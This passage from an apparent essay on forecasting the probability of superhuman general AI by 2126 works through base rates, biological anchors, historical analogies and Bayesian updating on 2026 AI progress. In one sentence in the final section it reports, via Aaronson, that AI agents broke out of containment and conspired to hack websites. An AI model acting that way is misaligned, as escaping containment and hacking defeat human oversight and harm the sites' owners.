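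The number of virtual successes determines how fast the forecaster learns from failure, and setting it to one is also a judgement call. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/150. With 0.1 virtual successes it falls to 1/600, which seems too drastic after 50 unsurprising failures. With ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson favours values between 0.5 and one. Using 0.5 would lower the forecaster's 21% to about 17%.

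### Choosing the first-trial probability

The main remaining task is to choose p. Davidson uses four comparison classes, some suggesting high values and others low ones. The last column below shows the formula's result for each value over the period to the end of 2126.

| Comparison class | First-trial probability that Davidson draws from it | Chance by the end of 2126 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 3%; 21%; 46% |
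| Other transformative technologies that scientists were working on in 2020 | At most 1/100 | At most 37% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 33% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 29% |

Ambitious technologies are the most important of the comparable cases. In a supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson lists past research successes. In 1900 doctors treated infections mostly with folk remedies, and by 1962 most of today's classes of antibiotics were on the market. The first commercial steam engine appeared in 1712, and by 1860 steam supplied 80% of power in the United States. The listed successes took 78 years on average, which might suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

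Davidson then lowers this probability for several reasons. AGI may be harder than anything on the list, and it may need many separate breakthroughs. Trying to build one particular thing may also succeed less often than exploring a new area. The most serious problem is that Davidson chose the examples knowing they had succeeded, so the projects that failed are missing. Davidson divides the probability by three for this reason alone and settles on 1/300 as a cautious estimate.

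The technologies under development in 2020 provide a check on p. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each has a high yearly chance of success, several should arrive every decade. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 to arrive in ten years, which rules out high values of p.

Davidson counts two technologies that have already transformed society, farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Most of the past 10,000 years saw almost no technological progress, so Davidson gives more weight to years with more of it. This gives an upper limit of 1/130 on the yearly chance, much higher than the two in 10,000 that weighting every year equally would suggest.

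The figure for mathematics comes from AI Impacts, which found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year. It rests on the best data of the four, but Davidson gives it the least weight because he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

Davidson's preferred range is 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. The preferred range gives a probability of 9% to 37% for the period to 2126.

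### Counting researchers or computing power

A year in which ten people study AI probably shouldn't count the same as a year in which a hundred thousand do. Davidson therefore considers two other definitions of a trial, a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system.

Davidson measures research effort in percentage increases because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI will take. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then counts for as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. Steady percentage growth therefore produces the same number of trials every year, and faster growth produces more. The number of American researchers across all fields grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson estimates 11% for AI, based on the number of published papers, so AI gets about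 two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. This raises Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. The estimate grows by less than the number of trials because the extra trials in the past all failed.

Computation grew faster still. Its price fell by a factor of about a hundred billion between 1956 and 2020, and developers had recently begun to spend much more on it. Counting it raises the central estimate for 2036 to 15%. These were the results in March 2021, as given in a shorter version of the work, Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*:

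| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year, AGI by 2036 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years, AGI by 2036 | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computation, AGI by 2036 | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined, AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| All combined, AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The combined central estimate gives equal initial weight to the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Davidson wrote twenty months before the release of ChatGPT and deliberately left out everything AI systems could already do.

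Counting researchers instead of years may not change a forecast for a whole century much. If the number of AI researchers grows 11% a year until 2036 and then at the ordinary rate, as Davidson assumed, the forecaster's 21% becomes about 20%, because the additional failures since 1956 slightly outweigh the additional chances before 2036. If the 11% growth continued until 2126, the figure would be 34%. But that would require more than 30,000 times as many researchers as today, and there aren't enough people.

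### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

The most common complaint about the method is that inventing something isn't like drawing lottery tickets. In the comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's report posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader argues that any invention's chance of success starts near zero and stays there until the necessary knowledge and materials exist, after which success soon becomes almost inevitable. On this view, a "first-trial probability" for 1957 is meaningless, and the assumption of a constant chance per year is false.

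Another commenter answers with the example of Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison's team tried thousands of plant materials, and each test was something like a lottery ticket. The critic replies that Edison joined late in the process, when other people had been developing electric bulbs for most of a century. Ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without making one.

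The critic is right about the history, but this changes the forecast less than one might expect. Davidson also tried a model in which researchers have to complete ten steps in order. Success is then very unlikely in the early decades, but after about 50 years the two models' yearly chances differ by less than a factor of two, because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps are left and there might be only one. This comparison holds only if both models give the same chance of success in the first hundred years.

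Someone who claims to know what is left to solve can get a much lower number. Davidson gives an example where each missing piece starts with Laplace's generous 50% and has resisted 64 years of effort. With one piece missing, the chance of AGI by 2120 is 61%. With two it is 37%, and with five it is 8%. The last two figures hold only if solving one piece is no evidence of how hard the others are, which is doubtful because a method that solves one problem in AI often helps with another. A list of missing pieces is also inside-view evidence, which the starting number is supposed to leave out.

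A forecaster can detect a bad first-trial probability by calculating what it implies for the earliest years. Laplace's rule gives 91% for the first ten years, which is absurd. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives about 3%, which is still too high for 1966, but the error matters little by 2126. The forecaster can also change the length of a trial from a year to a month while keeping the probability for the first century fixed. If the answer changes noticeably, there is a mistake somewhere.

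A related fault is that the formula makes success certain if people keep trying forever. Adding some probability that superhuman AI is impossible fixes this, but it can also turn an optimistic starting value into a pessimistic forecast. Suppose two people each start in 1956 with a 20% credence that superhuman AI is impossible. For the remaining 80%, one uses Laplace's rule and the other uses a starting value of 1/300. Laplace's rule made 70 years of failure so improbable that the first person is now about 95% sure that superhuman AI is impossible, and gives it only a 3% chance of arriving by 2126. The second person gives it 16%. This is another reason to avoid a starting value that the first few decades were bound to discredit.

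### When did people start trying?

The Dartmouth workshop is a natural starting point, but there are others. Engineers finished the first general-purpose digital computer in 1945. Around 2000, by one estimate that Davidson uses, a billion dollars could first buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. Philosophers began trying to turn reasoning into symbols around 1650, and people have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC.

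With p = 1/300, a start date of 2000 raises the forecaster's figure from 21% to 24%, and a start date of 1945 leaves it at 21%. Starting in 1650 lowers it to 13%, and starting in 5000 BC lowers it to about 1%. The 1% figure assumes that a Bronze Age year counts as much as a modern one. If each year counts in proportion to its technological progress, Davidson finds that the period from 5000 BC to 1956 equals about 139 modern years, and the forecaster's figure rises to 16%.

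Any start date between 1945 and 2000 therefore gives nearly the same answer if p is small. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start date from 1945 to 2000 raises the answer from 55% to 79%. The easiest way to check whether the choice strongly affects the result is to try several dates. If it does, the forecaster should either explain why one date is right or report the range of answers.

### Choosing the class to suit the conclusion

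People who doubt that superhuman AI will ever arrive can compare it with immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, while people who expect it soon can compare it with the atomic bomb. Fifteen years before the bomb, physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested using ancient ambitions like immortality as a reference class, along with several others, including hard business problems and the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version. Nobody has worked out what values of p these classes would give.

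This seems to me the most serious objection, and using several classes only reduces the problem, because Davidson still had to decide which four to use and how much to trust each. Davidson has also acknowledged that knowing AGI hadn't arrived by 2020 may have influenced the choice of 1/1000 to 1/100. If it did, the calculation counts the failure twice, once in p and once in m, and the result is too low.

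A few checks can reveal a biased choice of reference classes. It helps to write down the classes and their weights before doing the arithmetic, and to ask whether each class would still have seemed relevant if it had given the opposite answer. It also helps to look for failures, since a list of famous inventions contains none. Another check, which Davidson used, is to apply the same method to other things scientists are trying to build and see whether it predicts more revolutions than ever happen. A better test, which Davidson proposed but didn't do, would be to collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to transform the century and see how well the method would have predicted what became of them.

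### Leaving out what everyone can see

Davidson's forecaster is like someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since been told only, once a year, how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Such a person knows nothing about chess computers or chatbots. Leaving out this evidence, which is the most relevant there is, makes sense only for a starting estimate.

Leaving it out gives a starting number that later evidence can change. In 2021 Davidson thought that considering actual AI systems would lower the near-term estimates, because those systems were still far from AGI. Ruling out AGI by 2025 cut the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. A forecaster in December 2026 has much more progress to take into account, and most of it supports higher estimates.

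It is a mistake to quote the starting number as a finished forecast. One way to spot this is to ask what news about AI would have changed the number. If only the arrival of superhuman general AI would have, the number is still just a starting point. The opposite mistake is to count recent progress twice, by choosing a high p because chatbots are impressive and then raising the probability again because of the same chatbots.

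The illustrative forecaster takes p = 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956, and uses 21% as the starting number, with 9% to 37% as a reasonable range. These numbers show how the method works and are not a recommended forecast. They assume that research continues throughout the century, because Davidson counts a year as a trial only if people are seriously trying to build AGI. Davidson's definition of AGI requires less ability than the forecaster's question does, but the comparison classes are too loose to reflect the difference. As odds, 21% is 100 to 369, or about 0.27.

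## Arguing from analogies with brains, flight and other technologies

The starting estimate of 21% comes from counting how often people succeed at ambitious projects. It doesn't account for brains, which already produce general intelligence, or for fusion power, which physicists since the 1950s have expected within a few decades. Arguments about superhuman AI often use both as analogies.

### How an analogy differs from a base rate

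A base rate is a count across many cases, while an analogy applies a mechanism from one case to another. The psychologist Dedre Gentner writes in *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of* that the underlying intuition is that if two situations have substantial parallels, they probably have more. Suppose a town wants to know whether its new bridge will survive a flood. It could use a base rate, the share of the county's bridges that survived past floods, or an analogy with a bridge upstream. If the upstream bridge's piers sank in the last flood, the town should worry, even though this is only one case, because both bridges stand on the same clay.

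People don't usually pick analogies because the underlying mechanisms are similar. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) report in *Reviving inert knowledge* that past situations mostly come to mind because of surface similarities, such as similar characters and settings. AI may remind someone of nuclear weapons because both frighten governments, but that has no bearing on how hard either is to build.

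People also tend to stop at the first analogy that supports their view. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, give the example of an oil refinery that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved in Eastport, Maine. Officials relied only on the British port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most comparable site. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

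A forecaster can guard against both habits by working in this order:

1. State in one sentence the mechanism that the two cases share.
2. List the differences that could stop it from working in the new case.
3. Find an analogy that points the other way, and do the same for it.
4. Say what probability you would give if each analogy were all you had.

People often skip the step from showing that superhuman general AI is possible to showing that it is likely within a century. Someone could believe that "the brain proves it can be done" and still consistently put the probability at 5%.

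### What the brain and evolution show

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and, as far as anyone can tell, obeys ordinary physics. Since brains can reason, plan and invent, there is no obvious reason why matter arranged differently couldn't. Superhuman AI is therefore unlike perpetual motion, which physics forbids. Anyone who gives it a probability of 0.01% because it might be impossible has to explain which property of brains no machine could have.

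The brain is only a partial precedent for superhuman general AI. No human outperforms the best humans at virtually everything, so brains show that each ability is possible, but not that one system can have them all or exceed them. This gap is probably small, since computers don't share the brain's physical limits, such as having to fit through the birth canal and run on 20 watts.

The bigger gap is between showing that general intelligence is possible and showing that people can build it. Engineers can plan and understand what they are making, so they should be faster than evolution, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to work with. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have also pointed out that anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. We therefore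 can't infer from our own existence whether intelligence evolved easily or by a freak accident. Octopuses and crows are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved largely separately from ours, but neither has reached the human level.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used the brain analogy to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Earlier writers such as Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI for about the time when a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra said that such predictions left out the cost of finding the right program to run on that computer. Her report estimates that cost.

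Her target was "transformative AI", which would make the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She thought AI could do that while still being worse than people at some things, so her target is easier to reach than superhuman general AI.

The first step was to estimate how much computing a brain does. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith's central estimate was about 10^15 operations a second, where an operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition. That is roughly one operation per second for each of the brain's synapses, the connections between its cells.

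Cotra then allowed for engineers being worse designers than evolution. Eyes have many more megapixels than cameras and take less energy to make. Solar panels capture sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. She judged that AI designs in 2020 were a couple of factors of ten worse than nature's. But transformative AI wouldn't need all of a brain's abilities, so she reduced the allowance to one factor of ten and settled on a model ten times the size of a brain.

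The hardest step was estimating how much computing it would take to train such a model, meaning to adjust it on examples until it works. That depends heavily on how long the model has to act before it finds out whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, but one that plays the strategy game StarCraft may have to wait ten minutes. Cotra calls this the horizon length. Because she didn't know which length was right, she used three, along with three other ways of defining the computing that "trained" the human brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the estimates and the weight she put on each:

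| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A child's brain activity up to the age of 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of weeks to years | 10^37 | 20% |
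| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | More | 10% |

Finally, Cotra estimated when somebody could afford these amounts of computing. She assumed that better software would halve the computing needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She arrived at a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

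Two years later, Cotra moved the date by which she gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving from about 2050 to about 2040. She did so partly because she had come to think AI could transform the economy after automating only AI research, since the automated researchers could then develop AI to do other work. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

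### What went wrong, and what that says about the analogy

By 2026 many forecasters considered even 2040 a late estimate. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to software. Relying mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, Cotra had expected software improvements to make computing about 30% more effective each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Including growth in hardware and spending, the effective computing used for the largest models grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold forecast.

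The forecast date depends on how fast training compute grows. The largest model of 2020 took about 10^23 operations to train, so reaching 3 × 10^34 requires growth by a factor of 3 × 10^11. That would take roughly 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, or 11 years at 10.7-fold. (Cotra's own date was later than this suggests, because she expected growth to slow.) The growth rate has nothing to do with brains, so the forecast could be wrong by decades even if the analogy is sound.

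Critics have also attacked the analogy. The evolution anchor consists mostly of the nervous systems of tiny worms called nematodes. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* treats this as a sign that the whole method had lost its connection to reality. Alexander had argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The essay compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth after averaging in the Second Coming at one end and the arrival of generous aliens at the other. Even if these scenarios cancel out, the essay argues, including them is a reason to distrust the economist's other numbers.

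David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, found a more specific fault. Cotra used comparisons between nature and engineering, such as kidneys against dialysis machines, to set the level from which AI software would improve. That level has to depend on the date, but the comparisons mostly had nothing to do with the AI software of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Applying the first step of the procedure above would have revealed this. There is no shared mechanism, because progress in dialysis doesn't depend on whatever makes learning programs efficient.

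Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method useful for setting bounds, as he argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Bounds suit a question about the year 2126, because if even the evolution anchor becomes affordable well before then, it doesn't matter much whether the right figure was 10^32 or 10^37. The evolution anchor may not be a true upper limit, though. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that rerunning evolution would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, which could take far more computing than storing text.

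Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call the assumptions about brain computing "far more tenuous" than those behind forecasts of asteroid impacts. That is fair, but the biological anchors are still decent evidence that a shortage of computing won't prevent superhuman AI by 2126, because over a century that conclusion can hold even if the estimates are off by several factors of ten. They are much weaker evidence that somebody will find a method that uses the computing well.

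The forecaster shouldn't put Cotra's 78% into the calculation at this stage, because it already includes trends in AI software, hardware and spending. Those trends belong to the next step, so using the figure here would count them twice.

### Flight and nuclear energy

Birds showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. People who tried to copy their flapping wings mostly failed. In 1799 George Cayley sketched a machine with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion, and the Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane on that principle in December 1903. So the history of flight supports the idea that engineers can match nature using a different mechanism, and suggests that it may take them about a century.

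People more often bring up flight to make a point about experts. Wilbur Wright is supposed to have told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The source is good, because Wilbur reported the remark himself in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908. But he was recalling a private remark seven years later, made after a disappointing season of glider tests. It is also a poor example of an expert calling something impossible, because "not for fifty years" suggests that he would have said yes if asked in 1901 whether people would fly within a century.

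Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic power as moonshine in Leicester on 11 September 1933. In the usual account, Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it within a day. The Times reported on 12 September that Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms, which he called a very poor way of producing energy. He was right about that method, since nearly all the particles miss.

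Szilard later recalled reading the report in London and then thinking of a chain reaction while crossing a street. In a chain reaction, each split atom releases particles that split more atoms. He didn't know of any element that would behave this way. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium splits in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, nine years after the denial.

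Nine years is still short. Rutherford judged the goal by the methods he knew and did not foresee the missing idea. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is far away because today's methods can't reach it could be wrong for the same reason. But one discovery solved most of the problem in physics, because a chain reaction runs by itself once the right material is in place, and there may be no single discovery that does the same for intelligence.

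### Fusion and other goals that stay decades away

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a conference in Geneva that someone would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion power station supplies a grid. In December 2022 a laser experiment in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules out, but running the lasers took about 300 megajoules.

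Fusion is an awkward case for anyone who relies on the brain analogy, because it also occurs in nature. The Sun has run on fusion for more than four billion years. Physicists have understood the basic reactions since the late 1930s and built a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but they could not tell from any of this how long a power station would take. Gravity holds the Sun's fuel together, and engineers on Earth have to do it some other way. Similarly, a brain gets much of its structure from a genome that evolution shaped, and AI researchers have to find a substitute.

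Fusion power stayed decades away partly because solving one problem exposed another. As physicists made the fuel hotter, it leaked out of its magnetic container in new ways. Forecasts based only on the known problems were therefore repeatedly too optimistic. AI has a similar history. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

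The main difference between fusion and AI is how fast researchers can learn from their mistakes. ITER, a test fusion reactor in southern France, has been under construction since 2010, whereas many AI experiments take days. Researchers who can run thousands of experiments in the time it takes to build one reactor should solve a growing list of problems much sooner.

### Why collections of wrong denials mislead

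Books and websites collect quotations from experts who wrongly said something would never work. Because these collections omit the experts who were right, they make such predictions look nearly always wrong. For example, they would leave out an engineer who correctly said in 1950 that families wouldn't commute by helicopter in 1980.

Suppose experts make 1,000 confident predictions that various technologies will never work. If they are right 95% of the time, 50 predictions fail, compared with 500 if they are right half the time. Someone who wants twenty quotations of failed predictions can find them in either case. The collection is therefore about equally probable whether or not experts are reliable (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it should hardly change anyone's opinion of experts. It is still useful against extreme claims, because a few dozen failures are enough to show that an expert's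 "never" does not justify a probability of one in a million.

Lists of technologies that always seem decades away have the opposite bias. They leave out the ones that eventually worked, which makes delay look more permanent than it is. Powered flight would have belonged on such a list in 1902, and machine translation did for much of the following century.

Choosing the cases before looking at how they turned out, as Davidson proposed for comparison classes, would fix both problems. Until somebody does that for the goals people compare with AI, a forecaster should treat flight and fusion as examples of what can happen rather than evidence of how often it happens.

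### Do structured analogies improve forecasts?

Green and Armstrong tested whether a procedure makes analogies more reliable. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. They disguised the ones that had already ended. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes.

Some experts just picked an outcome. Others first listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its result to one of the outcomes. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as that expert's forecast, regardless of the expert's own prediction.

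| Method | Correct forecasts, averaged over the eight conflicts |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Unaided expert judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, one analogy only | 38% |
| Structured analogies, two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The fixed rule seems to have helped. When experts predicted something that contradicted their own analogies, they were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. More experience in conflict management didn't help. However, the study was small, and the 60% comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign people to the methods at random, and experts who can recall several similar conflicts may simply know more.

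A later test provides only weak evidence that analogies improve forecasts. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked business students how many of its objectives a disguised space mission would achieve. Of the students working alone, 23% chose the right range unaided and 27% did so after thinking of analogies. Each percentage represents about twelve correct answers, so the improvement may only reflect lower attendance in the second round. Groups did much better, at 57%, but there were at most eight of them, and their members had seen the question before.

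These results apply only partly to superhuman AI. Listing several cases should keep people from seizing on the first one they think of, on any subject. But Green and Armstrong's experts had often lived through similar disputes, while nobody has experience of superhuman AI arriving. The experiments also recorded which outcome people chose rather than the probability they gave it.

Applying the method to a long-run question can go badly. Green and Armstrong later looked for analogies to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". The wording alone is a problem, because people asked for cases similar to an "alarm" will tend to think of false alarms. Asking for analogies to "the AI revolution"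 or "the AI bubble" will cause the same problem.

### From 21% to 31%

The illustrative forecaster now has three ways to estimate the probability of superhuman general AI by the end of 2126, and gives a number for each. As before, the numbers are only examples.

The comparison classes give 21%. The forecaster settles on 60% for "nature already does it", given that flight took about a century of serious effort and fusion power is still unavailable after seventy years. For "always decades away", the forecaster says 15%, because they think most such goals will probably stay out of reach for another century, though some are eventually achieved. The last two figures are guesses, but a critic can see the reasoning behind them.

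Each weight is the forecaster's credence that this way of looking at the question is the best guide. With 0.4 on the comparison classes and 0.3 on each analogy, the result is:

0.4 × 21% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 8.4% + 18% + 4.5% = 30.9%, or about 31%

Green and Armstrong's results give some reason to be wary of averaging analogies. When they combined all of an expert's analogies instead of using the closest one, accuracy fell from 46% to about 40%. But their experts could say which past conflict was closest, and it is much harder to say whether superhuman AI is more like flight or fusion.

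Other weights give quite different answers:

| Comparison classes (21%) | Nature already does it (60%) | Always decades away (15%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 48% |

Each tenth of the weight moved from "always decades away" to "nature already does it" adds 4.5 percentage points to the result. The 60% matters about as much as the weights, since replacing it with 80% would raise the result from 31% to 37%.

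The analogies also double count some evidence. Davidson's most important class consists of ambitious but feasible technologies, so the 21% already reflects some of the brain's evidence for feasibility. Davidson also lowered the first-trial probability to allow for forgotten failures, which already accounts for part of the evidence from fusion. This overlap is a good reason to keep a large weight on the comparison classes and not let either analogy dominate the estimate.

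A probability of 31% corresponds to odds of about 0.45, up from 0.27. A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.7 would have produced the same increase, so the arguments about brains, aeroplanes and reactors have together changed the forecaster's estimate rather little.

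## Updating the number on AI progress

The 31% estimate leaves out what AI systems can do, which by late 2026 is a great deal. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptical computer scientists used to set two conditions for taking an AI takeover seriously, and AI has now met both. AI agents had to break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI had to solve major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems.

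### Choosing a likelihood ratio

The forecaster has to judge how much more probable the AI of late 2026 is if superhuman general AI arrives by the end of 2126 than if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, this ratio multiplies the odds, which stand at 0.45:

| Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 20 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 45 | 98% |

The illustrative forecaster uses 20 and gets 90%, with a range of 69% to 98%. These figures show the method and aren't a recommended forecast.

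One way to estimate the ratio is to imagine 1,000 histories in which superhuman AI arrives between now and 2126, and another 1,000 in which it doesn't. In most of the first group, it is still decades away in 2026, so AI at that point could easily be much worse than ours. Perhaps 200 histories in the first group have AI as good as ours by then. If 10 in the second group do too, the ratio is 200/10 = 20. If 40 do, it is 5, and if only 2 do, it is 100. With the 200 held fixed, lowering the second number from 40 to 2 raises the updated probability from 69% to 98%.

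In those rare histories, AI gets as far as it has today and then falls short for another hundred years. The remaining skills might be far harder than the ones it already has, or a war might destroy the industry. Governments might also ban superhuman AI, and they have more reason to as AI improves. The forecaster assumed that research would continue when choosing 31%, so strictly they should lower it before multiplying. But starting from 28% would only change the 90% to 89%.

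One way to choose between the ratios is to consider the probability each leaves for superhuman general AI not arriving within a century. An estimate of 98% leaves only 2% for every ban, war and dead end that could prevent it, which seems too low. An estimate of 69% leaves 31%, and someone who accepts that figure should be able to say what might stop AI for that long.

### Counting the same progress twice

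A forecaster could instead give each of AI's achievements its own ratio. Suppose AI does surprisingly well on four standard tests of ability, and each result seems three times as probable if superhuman AI is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying the ratios gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which raises the probability of superhuman AI from 31% to 97%.

This would be correct only if the results were independent, and benchmark results rarely are. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to one development, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Measures can also overlap in what they test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks the models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Todd, in *Are the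 last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that this "time horizon" tracks the AI company Anthropic's own index of ability, probably because both rely heavily on coding.

The right ratio for a second result depends on the first:

combined ratio = ratio for the first result × ratio for the second, given the first

If one new training method explains all four benchmark results, then after seeing the first, you should expect the other three whether or not superhuman AI is coming. The ratios for those three might be 1.2, 1.1 and 1, so the combined ratio for all four is about 4 and the new probability is 64%. The illustrative forecaster avoids counting related results as independent by treating the AI of late 2026 as one piece of evidence.

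### METR's estimate of acceleration

Tests are also becoming less useful as models become too capable for them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. An alternative is to check whether AI is speeding up AI research inside a company that develops it.

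Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the pace of AI progress. They examined internal test results, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

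The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

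If the estimate is roughly right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves through better software and more computing. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and computing still contributes one, software must contribute three.

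Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for software progress to be two to three times faster, which would take four to nine times the labour. She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

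Cotra calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The reasoning is sound, but each step amplifies the uncertainty in the one before. For example, if software has to go only 1.5 times as fast, rather than three times, the square is 2.25 instead of nine.

### Three revisions in one year

The AI Futures Project published three sets of forecasts in 2026, each with earlier dates than the last. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. In November they focused on a more demanding milestone, a "Superhuman AI Researcher" that could replace even the best human researchers.

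| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The April revision relied mostly on METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo had thought they were doubling every 5.5 months and now thought they were doubling every four. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That model's measured time horizon was already in the data, so counting his impression as additional evidence is fair only if it reflected something the measurement had missed.

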